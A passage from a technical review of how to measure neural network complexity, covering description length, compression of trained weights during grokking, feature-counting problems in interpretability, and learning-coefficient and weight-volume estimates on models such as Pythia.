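| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 | 139, 0.1% | 460, 0.2% | 600, 11.4% |
| Two kinds of nested brackets | 579 | 327, 2.0% | 1,629, 16.1% | 2,248, 21.3% |
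| Small fragment of English | 870 | 414, 2.0% | 1,215, 12.6% | 1,330, 21.0% |

The networks selected under L1 and L2 fitted the training strings better than the perfect network did, but they did worse on the test strings. They had memorised chance patterns in the training sample. The search with MDL kept the perfect network or replaced it with a shorter one.

The shorter networks were not always perfect. On the fragment of English, the 414-bit network gave some legal next symbol a probability of zero, which would make that symbol's code length infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced such zeros with a tiny probability before scoring. MDL had still worked as designed, because the network fitted the training strings as well as the perfect one and was 456 bits shorter. The training strings didn't contain enough evidence to justify the extra bits needed to encode the missing rule.

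In another experiment, Abudy and colleagues started ordinary gradient descent from perfect networks. On the task with equal numbers of a's and b's, the encoded length of the weights grew from 274 bits to about 5,500 without a penalty, 5,900 with L1 and 5,600 with L2, and the test score got slightly worse in all three cases. Much of this growth probably comes from encoding the weights as fractions. When training moves a weight from 1 to 1.0003, its fraction becomes much longer even if the network's behaviour hardly changes. The uncompressed length stayed the same. The penalties were tested at a single fixed strength, and a better choice might have done less damage.

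These results provide stronger evidence about keeping short solutions than about finding them. The networks had at most a few dozen units, and each genetic search ran on about 250 processor cores for up to two days. A comparable search is not practical for a network with millions of weights.

### A description length that gradient descent can use

Shaw and colleagues looked for a score that would work for Transformers. In a two-part code for labels, the prior over the weights determines which regularities have short descriptions, so a poor prior gives some regular data a long description. They prove that some two-part codes are as short as any other on every data set, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the data. Such a code must represent every computable function f at a length within a constant of its Kolmogorov complexity, K(f).

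No finite Transformer can do that, but a family of them can approach it as the number of layers and the input length grow. In the proof, most of the weights form a fixed interpreter that imitates a Turing machine. The program is stored in a list of learned vectors placed before the input, and the prior gives a z-bit program a description length of z bits.

The same construction shows the problem with writing out every weight. Suppose the program has 1,000 bits and the network has room for a million. If the code rounds the weights to a few values, reuses one layer's weights in every layer, and includes only as many vectors as the program needs, the bound is about 1,020 bits plus a constant. Without these steps, the bound grows in proportion to the available room and the number of layers, even though the function is the same. Storing the program in the network's weight matrices instead of the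 added vectors also makes the description longer, because the number of weights in that construction grows with the square of the program's length.

Shaw and colleagues then tried a version that gradient descent can minimise. Like Hinton and van Camp's method, it gives each weight a distribution instead of a value. But all the weights in a group share a prior made of several bell curves, so weights that cluster around a few values take fewer bits to describe. The researchers trained Transformers to classify whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and tested them on strings longer than those in training.

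| Starting weights | Training score | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit only | – | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks got every training string right. The score correctly ranks the hand-built network far ahead, with a weight description over 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent from random weights failed to find anything close. Shaw and colleagues suggest that a collapsed prior may be one cause. In a simpler task where random starting weights led to the same failure, the learned prior had collapsed into a curve with a single peak, while the prior in the hand-built solution had several narrow peaks.

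A trained network can therefore be much longer than the shortest network for its task, even when the training score rewards shortness. Its length depends on the optimiser as well as the task, so a long description of its weights does not mean the task is complex.

### Counting the parts of an explanation

Explanations that list their parts have similar problems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is arbitrary. For a dictionary of 25,000 features, recording the order wastes about 330,000 of the decoder's 134 million bits.

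The waste is much larger in the messages for individual tokens. The usual formula adds up the bits for naming each active feature, which includes bits for the order in which the sender names them. The receiver doesn't need the order because it only adds the features together. With 65 active features, the order takes up 302 of the 1,405 bits per token. For the 205 weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues' model needs on a typical token, it takes up about 1,280 of the 2,700 bits used to name them. Counting these extra bits can affect a ranking. Under the usual formula, doubling the dictionary shortens the message if it removes at least three of the 65 active features, but under a code that ignores order it must remove at least four.

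The number of features also depends on a choice made before training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight sparse autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features. When they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, some reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others duplicated what was already there, often as finer or combined versions. They also broke down the features of a large dictionary and found that one for "Einstein" was a mixture of directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They found no size at which the dictionary was both complete and made of indivisible parts, and they call the choice of size subjective.

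Their example of coloured shapes shows how the count can mislead. A network that represents three colours and three shapes could have six features, two of them active at a time, or nine features such as "blue square", with one active. The nine-feature scheme looks simpler if we count active features, but the six-feature scheme looks simpler if we count dictionary entries. If all the combinations are equally common, an ideal code needs log2 9, or 3.17 bits, to name what is present under either scheme. Features that always occur together are even harder to count. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training only to reconstruct activations cannot separate two such features without further assumptions, so the count could be one or two.

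Parameter decomposition is less exposed to this problem because its components must add up to the original weights and pass an ablation test. But the number of components in use still depends on a threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues classify each piece as either important or unimportant on an input, although pieces affect the output by degrees. They suggest training a version that can give descriptions ranging from short and rough to long and accurate. The 205 pieces per token would then be one point on a curve of length against accuracy. The ablation test also depends on how pieces are grouped. If two unimportant pieces count separately, the test can remove any amount of each, but if they count as one component, it has to remove the same share of both. A decomposition might therefore pass under one grouping and fail under another.

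The choice of vocabulary makes the biggest difference when the parts are regions of the input space. In a network whose neurons replace negative values with zero, each neuron divides the inputs into those that make it active and those that leave it at zero. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a network by the regions, or polytopes, that these divisions create together. Within a region the network is a single linear formula, so a list of the regions and their formulas describes it completely.

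A layer of 20 neurons that reads 20 numbers has 400 weights and 20 offsets, or 420 numbers in total. Its boundaries can create 2^20 regions, just over a million, and writing out a separate formula of 420 numbers for each would take about 440 million numbers. Black and colleagues note that the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gains neurons, though more slowly than one might naively expect. For example, 20 neurons that read only two numbers create at most 211 regions. Black and colleagues accept that regions are much harder to reason about than directions and need to predict a network's behaviour better to be worth using.

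Both descriptions of the layer are exact, though one is a million times longer than the other. The formula for each region is the original table of weights with some rows set to zero, and a string of 20 bits, one per neuron, records which rows. A short program can produce the whole list from the 420 numbers, so the Kolmogorov complexities of the two descriptions differ by at most a small constant.

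## Can compression programs measure how much structure a network has?

Training may change how far a program such as gzip or bzip2 can shrink the file of weights, even though the uncompressed length stays the same. As with any lossless compression, the compressed size is an upper bound on K(w), so a small file shows that a short description exists, but a large file doesn't rule one out.

### Most of the file is random digits

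Many large language models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets the weight's rough size), and seven for the fraction, which holds the remaining digits. *ZipServ* (2026) reports that the exponents in three language models with 8 to 32 billion weights have an entropy of only 2.57 to 2.74 bits, because most weights are of similar size. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and the fraction have close to their full entropy. A code that treats each weight separately can therefore cut 16 bits to about 10.6 without loss.

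This saving is almost unrelated to what the models have learned. *LCT* (2026) calculates that random draws from a bell curve, stored in the same format, have an entropy of 10.46 bits each. *ZipNN* (2024) randomly shuffled a model's weights, which destroys whatever it computes, and compressed the exponents again. The compression ratio changed by at most 0.05%. If the 67-million-weight language model follows the same pattern, its weights shrink from 1.07 billion bits to about 0.7 billion whether or not it has been trained.

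The digits that won't compress come largely from the random starting weights and the randomness of training. They look the same as learned digits, but we can remove some of them and check whether the network still works.

### Compression with a tolerance

An image format such as JPEG makes files much smaller by dropping fine detail that people hardly notice. Rate-distortion theory describes this trade-off between the number of bits (the rate) and the error (the distortion). For a single object x, the rate at a tolerance ε is

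r(ε) = the smallest K(y) among all y whose distortion from x is less than ε.

De Rooij and Vitányi used this idea in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* to remove noise from individual objects, with ordinary compressors in place of K. Aaronson and colleagues similarly smoothed and rounded the picture of their simulated coffee cup before compressing it, but they chose arbitrarily how much detail to drop.

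For a neural network, the training loss can settle which details matter. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, accept a coarser set of weights if it changes the loss by less than ε. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Replace each weight matrix with a matrix of lower rank, if that takes fewer numbers. A 128-by-512 matrix has 65,536 numbers, and each rank-one piece takes 640, so the replacement saves space if it uses at most 102 pieces. A threshold τ sets how many of the largest pieces to keep.
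2. Round every number to the nearest multiple of a step Δ.
3. Check the loss. If it has changed by less than ε, compress the result with bzip2 and record the file size.
4. Try other values of τ and Δ, and keep the smallest file that passes the check.

The result is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the coarser weights. It gives little information about K(w) for the original weights, which still include all the noise.

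### The rise and fall of complexity during grokking

DeMoss and colleagues applied this procedure to small transformers learning arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, so that 100 + 50 = 37. Each operation has 12,769 possible questions. The networks trained on 20% of them for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division. After a few hundred steps, such a network can answer every training question correctly but still fail on new ones. Much later, around step 100,000 in one example, it suddenly gets the new ones right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

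Grokking happened only in networks trained with regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler weights. DeMoss and colleagues regularised some networks with weight decay alone, and others with weight decay, random noise added to the weights and a penalty that favours low rank. The compressed size of the regularised networks rose while they memorised the training questions and fell as they began to generalise. The unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size rose and stayed high.

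The result depended on how well the procedure removed noise. The full procedure produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than running bzip2 on the raw weights, and the bzip2 files stayed almost the same size throughout training. Rounding without the low-rank step gave files about twice as large as the full procedure did. With rounding alone, the rise and fall in size still appeared in networks trained with the combined regularisation, but not for addition and subtraction in networks trained with weight decay alone.

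The main results use a generous tolerance of ε = 1. If the loss is in nats, as usual, guessing at random among 113 answers has a loss of about 4.7. A network that was almost certain of each right answer could pass the check after compression while typically giving that answer a probability of only 37%. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, so this choice is unlikely to have caused it, but the size of the file at any moment does depend on the tolerance.

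The compressed files are also too long to count as short descriptions of the data. Judging by its layers, the one-layer network has roughly 200,000 weights, or over six million bits at 32 bits each. A fortyfold reduction would leave more than 100,000 bits. Writing out the answers to the 2,554 training questions directly takes only 2,554 × log2 113, or about 17,400 bits.

A short file could guarantee good performance on new questions. With probability at least 1 − δ,

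test error ≤ training error + √((K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. With 2,554 examples, K must be below roughly 5,000 for the formula to rule out a test error of 100%. None of the networks came close enough for the bound to be informative, although those with the combined regularisation had the lowest bounds. The file sizes therefore show when a network became simpler, but they don't explain why it generalised.

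### Weight norm, and what causes what

Measuring the weight norm is a simpler way to track complexity, since weight decay makes the norm smaller. DeMoss and colleagues object that a network whose weights are all 10 has a larger norm than one whose weights are all 1 but is no more complex. They also point out that a positive weight of size up to λ, stored in steps of δ, can hold log2(λ/δ) bits. Weight decay makes λ smaller, but a network can still keep information in the low-order digits of its weights. Adding noise during training makes the usable step δ larger, which erases those digits.

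High-norm networks can generalise too. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang et al. (2025) designed an optimiser that finds such networks without constraining the weights, and they present these networks as counterexamples to theories that explain grokking by weight norm alone. This doesn't conflict with Musat's theorem, which concerns the smallest norm possible for a network that computes a given function, not the norm of a particular trained network.

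DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism driving grokking. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) gives evidence against this. Compression began only after test accuracy had started to rise, in all 45 runs of one type of network and with 28 of 29 random seeds for another. Forcing the weight matrices to have low rank did not make grokking happen sooner. The study measures compression by the number of directions each matrix needs, so its results don't contradict the file-size curves, but they suggest that networks become compressible as a result of generalising, or alongside it.

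The same study warns that the choice of distortion matters. A network can give the same top answer while its probabilities change a great deal, so compression found by counting the directions needed to preserve accuracy may disappear when we count those needed to preserve the outputs.

### Counting linear pieces

File sizes measure the weights, but we can also measure how complicated the network's function is. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) builds on the linear regions of the polytope description. Its linear mapping number estimates how many linear formulas a network needs for a given set of inputs. It also works for networks with smooth functions, whose regions have no sharp edges.

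Computing the linear mapping number starts with running the network at 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between two inputs. If the same linear formula covers both inputs, the outputs also lie on a straight line. The score for the pair is the share of the outputs' variation that a straight line explains, averaged over all the outputs, so it lies between 0 and 1. The scores for all pairs form a matrix. Its eigenvalues, scaled to add up to 1, are treated as a probability distribution with an entropy of S bits, and the linear mapping number is 2^S. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with scores of 1 within groups and 0 between them, the result is 3. A network with no nonlinear functions gets 1, however large its weights.

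Liu and colleagues trained small three-layer networks to add modulo 31, to combine rearrangements of four objects, and to compute XOR, a bitwise comparison of two strings of five binary digits. In all three tasks, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. During this period it was also nearly a linear function of the test loss, whereas weight norm had a complicated relation to test loss.

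On XOR, the number reached 15 after the network generalised, climbed to about 20 and fell again. A network can handle each of the five digits with four cases or, by treating (0, 1) and (1, 0) alike, with three. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between these two solutions, since 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20. They did not look inside the network to check, but they would not have got the idea from a file size.

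For modular addition, the linear mapping number gave a useful curve only in the first hidden layer, and there is no obvious way to know which layer to choose in a larger network. Liu and colleagues estimate a network's compressed information as the linear mapping number times the size of one formula. But, as with polytopes, a list of the formulas can be much longer than a list of the weights they share. An untrained network also has a low linear mapping number, because it is nearly linear.

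### Scoring blocks with small Turing machines

General-purpose compressors look mainly for repetition and uneven frequencies. The block decomposition method, the estimator that Bakhtiarifard and colleagues applied to trained weights, tries to find short programs as well. It looks up the complexity of each small block in a table of how often small Turing machines print that block. The largest such table took 450 processor-days and covered more than 26 trillion machines. To score a large grid of bits, the method cuts it into blocks, usually four by four, and adds

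Σ (estimated complexity of the block + log2 of the number of times it occurs)

over the distinct blocks. If every block had a complexity of 1 bit, the sequence A, A, B, A would score 1 + log2 3 + 1, or about 3.6 bits, and A, B, C, D would score 4.

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, compared this method with the entropy of the same blocks. They trained networks with single-bit weights to read shrunken MNIST digits, using 200 networks for each of five sizes, and measured how closely each score followed the training loss from one pass through the data to the next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the correlation. The number of weights follows from the layer sizes.

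| Hidden layers | Weights | Test accuracy | Block decomposition | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | about 900 | 51.5% | 0.72–0.81 | 0.45–0.53 |
| 32 and 16 | about 3,900 | 79.8% | 0.90–0.92 | 0.69–0.74 |
| 128 and 64 | about 21,600 | 89.0% | 0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| 32 and 16, random data | about 3,900 | – | 0.72–0.77 | 0.76–0.80 |

Block decomposition did better at every size on real digits, but its lead shrank as the networks grew. The last row is a control with random inputs and labels, so the networks could only memorise. Both scores still had correlations above 0.7 with the loss, and entropy did slightly better. Sakabe and colleagues conclude that block decomposition helps only where there is structure to find. The control also shows how easily such correlations arise. The researchers smoothed both series and left out the final passes, and two smooth series that mostly fall together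 will correlate strongly whatever the cause.

### Why the block method fails on large networks

The inventors of the block decomposition method said in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) that it behaves like Shannon entropy when it loses accuracy. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation* (2026) notes that, for large objects, the difference between the method's estimate and block entropy becomes negligible relative to the number of blocks.

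Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* when the Turing-machine table stops adding much to the score. There are only 2^16, or 65,536, different four-by-four blocks of bits. If blocks appear at random, 90% of the possible blocks will have appeared after about 151,000 blocks, which hold 2.4 million bits. Beyond that point the score grows almost entirely through the block counts.

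The score also leaves out the order of the blocks. For example, 67 million random bits, one for each weight of the language model, form about 4.2 million blocks, so each of the 65,536 possible blocks appears about 64 times. The formula adds log2 64 = 6 bits for each possible block, or about 400,000 bits in total, plus a fixed amount for the blocks themselves. But stating which block goes where takes 16 bits per position, or 67 million bits in total, so at this size the score is no longer an upper bound on K.

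Another problem is that earlier studies kept only one bit per weight, its sign, which for an ordinary network throws away most of the information. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues instead round each weight to eight bits, then put all the first bits in one grid, all the second bits in another, and so on. They score each bit plane separately, add the results, and divide by the score of a randomly initialised network. A ratio of 1 means the weights look as random as they did at the start.

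The experiments trained four networks with 0.57 to 13.7 million weights to classify small pictures of clothing. With more training data, test accuracy rose and the ratio fell. At the end, the score was 90% to 97% below its starting value. Neither gzip on the raw weights nor the older method on the signs tracked learning this way. The score also rose when a network began to overfit. In a grokking experiment with arithmetic modulo 97, it stayed high until the network generalised, then began to fall and kept falling. This fits the timing in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*.

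The new method still has the problem of scale, but at larger sizes. Each bit plane reaches the 90% point at 2.4 million weights, and the largest of the four networks has a single matrix of 8.4 million. Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues argue that the remaining differences are large enough to separate simpler networks from more complex ones. They also found that gzip gave clearer results on bit planes than on raw weights, so some of the improvement comes from rounding and rearranging the weights, not from the Turing machines.

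The learned structure shows up in the high-order bit planes. In 100 trained vision models with 1.3 to 99.9 million weights, these planes scored lower than in random networks, while the low-order planes looked random. In five of the best-known image classifiers, only the top five of 16 planes scored meaningfully lower. Rounding the weights of these models to between four and six bits did little harm to accuracy, as we would expect if the low-order bits are mostly noise.

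### Testing an estimator on known structure

The Mosaic-of-Motifs networks offer a useful check because they are built from reusable blocks, so their structure is known. After every training step, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues pick some of the network's current blocks at random as motifs and replace every block with the nearest motif. This guarantees an upper bound on the K of the weights, up to a constant. The table shows results for Tiny-ViT, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Percentages give the number of motifs relative to the number of blocks, and the last column gives the older, sign-based block decomposition score relative to its value at random initialization.

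| Constraint | Test accuracy | Bound shorter by | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 1.0× | 1.00 |
| Motifs of 2 weights, 5% | 87.0% | 3.0× | 1.00 |
| Motifs of 4 weights, 5% | 85.9% | 5.5× | 1.00 |
| Motifs of 4 weights, 0.1% | 51.0% | 11.5× | 1.00 |
| 4 bits per weight | 86.9% | 8.0× | 0.97 |

The estimator gives the same score to a network with no imposed structure and to one whose description is more than eleven times shorter. Low scores can also mislead, because a network with simple weights may have learned nothing. With very few motifs, an image classifier called ResNet20 scored 0.01 but was right only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten categories.

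In the table, ordinary rounding to four bits also gives a shorter bound than the motifs do at similar accuracy, partly because each weight in a motif still takes 32 bits. Small motifs worked nearly as well in larger models, but motifs of four weights hurt performance considerably. In SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights, they raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 9.55 to between 13.7 and 15.4.

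### Comparing checkpoints and comparing designs

Compression scores are most trustworthy for comparing snapshots of the same network during training, as the grokking curves do. The snapshots have the same number of weights in the same layout. If the researcher also uses the same compressor and tolerance, any change in score must come from the weights. Even then, an improved score means only that the weights have become easier for that particular program to compress.

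Comparing different designs is much harder, because arbitrary choices affect each design's score by a different amount. When Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues flattened the weights of one image classifier in a different order, some planes' ratios rose by up to 12.5 percentage points, but the ratios of three other models hardly changed. The treatment of extreme weights matters even more. For the highest-order plane, the median ratio over the 100 vision models was 89% when they clipped the most extreme 0.1% of weights, 78% when they clipped 0.01%, and 35% with no clipping. A few very large weights stretch the range used for rounding, so most other weights get the same leading bits and the plane looks simple for a reason that has little to do with what the network has learned.

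A compressor also misses any regularity it can't express. Suppose a column of 113 weights follows a cosine wave, rounded to multiples of 0.01. Coding each value separately takes up to about 860 bits. A program can store the frequency in 7 bits and compute the rest with a short formula, but bzip2 finds almost no repeated sequences in such a column. A low-rank approximation reduces the number of waves to store, but it still stores each one number by number. If a network replaced a memorised table with an exact formula, its compressed file size could therefore reflect only part of the improvement.

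Compressing a network to a small file doesn't reveal its structure. As *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* notes, networks trained on modular arithmetic can learn different algorithms, and two such networks could compress to the same size. The smallest file found by DeMoss and colleagues' procedure decompresses into several tables of rounded numbers, and someone would still have to work out from those tables how the network adds.

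## Can the volume of equivalent parameters replace the length of the weights?

A compression program can shorten a list of weights only by using the kinds of regularity its designers built in. Another way to measure a trained network is to work out what share of all possible weight settings gives nearly the same function. The larger that share, the fewer bits it takes to specify the function, so even a network with billions of weights can have a short description. Bernstein and Yue's search through random settings relied on the same idea.

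### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight b and then by a weight a, so its output is abx. The output equals the input whenever ab = 1, for example when (a, b) is (1, 1), (2, 0.5) or (−1, −1). This is an example of degeneracy, where many parameter settings compute the same, or nearly the same, function. The formula a + bx also has two weights, but it equals 1 + x only when a and b are both 1.

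Let each weight lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so that the possible settings form a square W with an area of 16. If the inputs average 0 and have a spread of 1, the mean squared error is (ab − 1)² for the network that should return x, and (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² for the formula that should return 1 + x. Let V(ε) be the area of the settings whose error is at most ε. A code that gives the function a probability equal to its share of the square can then locate it in

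log2(Vol(W) / V(ε)) bits.

| Model | Target function | Share of settings with error up to 0.0001 | Bits to locate it | Bits at a tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + bx | 1 + x | 1 in 51,000 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| abx | x | 1 in 289 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| abx | 0 | 1 in 57 | 5.8 | 8.7 |

Writing out two weights at 16 bits each takes 32 bits in all three cases. The volume code also gives different lengths to two functions of the same network. The function 0 takes fewer bits than x because the output is close to zero whenever either weight is small.

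For a large network, V(ε) includes every reordering of the neurons and every value of a weight that has no effect, so the volume code uses no bits to specify the order of the neurons or the random incoming weights of an unused neuron.

### The learning coefficient

Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold adds 6.6 bits for a + bx, because the acceptable region shrinks in two directions. For abx with the target x it adds only 3.3 bits, because the region is a thin strip along a curve and shrinks only in width. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for degenerate models, describes this behaviour in general. For small ε, and an error that varies smoothly enough with the weights,

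V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. Each halving of the tolerance adds about λ bits. For a + bx, λ is 1. For abx it is 1/2 with either target, but m is 2 when the target is 0, where the lines a = 0 and b = 0 cross.

Statisticians call a model regular if different weight settings always give different functions and the error rises quadratically in every direction. A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2. Degeneracy lowers λ. As Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) explain in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a direction in which the error rises only as the fourth power of the distance contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, and an unused direction contributes nothing.

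The learning coefficient λ has a limited link to Kolmogorov complexity. In a discussion of the post *Proof idea*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet considers refining weights that are already accurate to a tolerance ε to a smaller tolerance η. Each halving of the tolerance takes about λ bits, which suggests that the conditional complexity of the refined weights is at most about λ log2(ε/η). With λ = 100, ten halvings take about 1,000 bits. This leaves out the bits needed to specify the weights to tolerance ε, which may be most of the description.

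### A two-part code built from volumes

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used these volumes to extend minimum description length to degenerate models. They measure a code by its redundancy, the number of bits it spends beyond what a sender who knew the true distribution of the data would spend. They prove that, for n observations, some two-part code has a redundancy of

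λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For a regular model the main term is (d/2) log n, the same as the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. That term came to roughly 100 million bits for Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 network. If the network's λ were 1,000, the main term would be about 15,600 bits, but nobody knows its λ.

The code works as follows:

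1. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of probability distributions, chosen so that every distribution the model can express is within a KL divergence of ε from one on the grid.
2. They give each grid distribution a probability of roughly V/Vol(W), where V is the volume of the weight settings that come within ε of it. Its codeword is therefore log2(Vol(W)/V) bits long.
3. The sender finds the distribution that fits the data best, transmits the codeword of the nearest grid distribution, and uses that distribution to encode the data.

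An error of ε per observation adds about nε bits to the encoded data, so Urdshals and colleagues set the tolerance ε to a constant divided by n, which keeps this extra length bounded. A much finer grid would lengthen the codeword without shortening the encoded data, because with n observations even the best-fitting distribution is off by about 1/n. If the tolerance were g times larger, the extra data length would grow in proportion to g, while the codeword would shrink only by an amount proportional to log g. With ε proportional to 1/n, Watanabe's volume formula turns log2(Vol(W)/V) into the stated redundancy. The grid distribution depends on the data, so the proof also requires showing that the volume around it is close to the volume around the true distribution.

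The proof assumes that the model can express the true distribution exactly, that it gives every possible observation at least a fixed minimum probability, and that the observations are independent draws from one source. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. Treating each block of text as one observation makes it more reasonable for pretraining, but the theory does not yet explain abilities gained from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The loss must also be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks that replace negative values with zero break this condition.

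The bounded remainder may matter more in practice than any of these assumptions. It stays bounded as n grows, but it can be enormous for a particular network, and making it negligible may take more data than any real data set contains. The theorem gives only the rate at which the description grows with n, not the total length of a finite network's description.

A degenerate model can also have several solutions, each with its own λ, and the shortest code may switch between them as the data grow. Suppose one solution has λ = 10 but uses 0.01 extra bits per observation, while another has λ = 100 and uses no extra bits. The first gives the shorter total code until about 155,000 observations. The same trade-off arises between separate models, but here it occurs between parameter settings of a single network.

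### Compressing the Pythia models

To connect the theory with practical compression, Urdshals and colleagues consider rounding every weight to a grid of spacing h. If the cell around the trained weights, with a volume of about h^d, has to be no larger than V(ε), then each weight needs about

(λ/d) × log2(1/ε) bits.

They present this as an informal argument, and it compares only volumes, not shapes. For the network abx with the target x, the region of acceptable weights at a tolerance of 0.0001 has the same area as a square with sides of 0.24. But the region is a curved strip only about 0.014 wide near (1, 1), so no such square fits inside it. Rounding each weight separately can't take advantage of a strip that runs diagonally.

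They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They took snapshots between training steps 2,000 and 90,000, estimated the learning coefficient of each, and measured how far they could compress it before its loss rose by 0.5.

| Compression method | Relation to the estimated learning coefficient |
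|---|---|
| Rounding, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | A straight line over much of training (R² of at least 0.98): a higher coefficient means finer rounding |
| Rounding, with the range set by the largest weight | The same trend, with worse straight-line fits |
| Replacing matrices with lower-rank ones | Mostly the same trend, but flat late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly less tolerance of noise as the coefficient rises |
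| Adding noise of equal size to every weight | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads and retraining | Curves too uneven for a comparison |

The straight-line fits leave out some snapshots at the ends of training. The uniform noise may have given a different result because the typical size of the weights changes during training, so noise of a fixed size is larger relative to the weights at some times than at others.

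These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are weaker evidence for it than an R² of 0.98 suggests. In most of the models, the estimated coefficient rises smoothly with training, and plotting compressibility against the training step instead gives similar curves. Much of the correlation may therefore come from a shared trend over training, as with the block scores that Sakabe and colleagues compared with training loss.

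The estimated coefficients also don't fit the formula. They are in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of weights. With λ = 500 and a billion weights, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, while any rounding scheme uses at least one bit, so the omitted constants would have to account for nearly all the bits. Urdshals and colleagues list such unrealistically low values among the problems with current estimates, and they compare only snapshots of the same model, using the same settings.

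### What the estimates measure

The estimator samples weights near the trained ones, weighting them by e^(−nβ × loss), so a larger nβ favours low loss more strongly. If the volume shrinks as ε^λ, the average rise in loss over these samples is λ/(nβ), so multiplying that average by nβ gives λ. In practice, a random walk guided by gradients draws the samples, and a penalty of strength γ keeps them near the trained weights.

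The settings strongly affect the result. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the sampling is perfect, a direction of curvature μ contributes (1/2) × μ/(μ + 10) to the estimate. Only directions with a curvature well above 10 contribute close to the full 1/2, which probably explains some of the low values. Each sampling walk also had only 100 or 200 steps.

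Ji and colleagues found further problems in a Pythia model with a billion weights. Under the standard settings, the draws changed each weight by several times its own size and altered the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. Stronger penalties kept the draws close, but the estimate then reflected almost nothing but the penalty. Ji and colleagues also pointed out that earlier work at this scale had not separated the estimate from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory.

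They therefore restricted the draws to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified by intervening on the model. Across 154 training snapshots, changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its effect on the task (median rank correlation 0.51), but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. So geometry gives some information about which parts matter for a computation, but much of the link comes from curvature, not from the degeneracy that distinguishes the theory from older ones.

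*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the evidence on training stages is mostly retrospective. After training, researchers have matched changes in the estimated coefficient to events they already knew about, but nobody has yet used it to predict one.

### Measuring the volume directly

Researchers can also estimate V(ε) itself instead of its growth rate. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights, pick random directions, and search along each for the distance at which the outputs differ from the original by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They combine these distances into a volume, weighting each setting of the weights by its probability under random initialization. By Hinton and van Camp's bits-back argument, the negative logarithm of this weighted volume is a description length for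 the network.

Randomly sampled directions almost always miss the few in which the region extends furthest, which can make the volume estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small. Using information the training algorithm already collects to favour flat directions reduces this error. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability of drawing an equivalent network is about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

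This probability corresponds to a description of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is longer than writing out the weights at 32 bits each. The true volume is therefore probably much larger than the estimate. The estimated volume shrank roughly as ε^(d/2), as if the network had no degeneracy. Scherlis and Belrose attribute this to their choice of distance or of prior. Their use of straight lines may also contribute, because nearly every random direction has some steep component, which makes the distance along that direction shrink as √ε.

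Even so, the estimates can rank networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with an extra penalty that made it do badly on certain held-out images while still fitting its training data. Its final volume was smaller than that of an ordinarily trained copy, so its description was longer. The difference appeared on images unrelated to those used in the penalty. During ordinary training the volume fell, as we would expect if the weights were storing more information.

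### Simple is not the same as short

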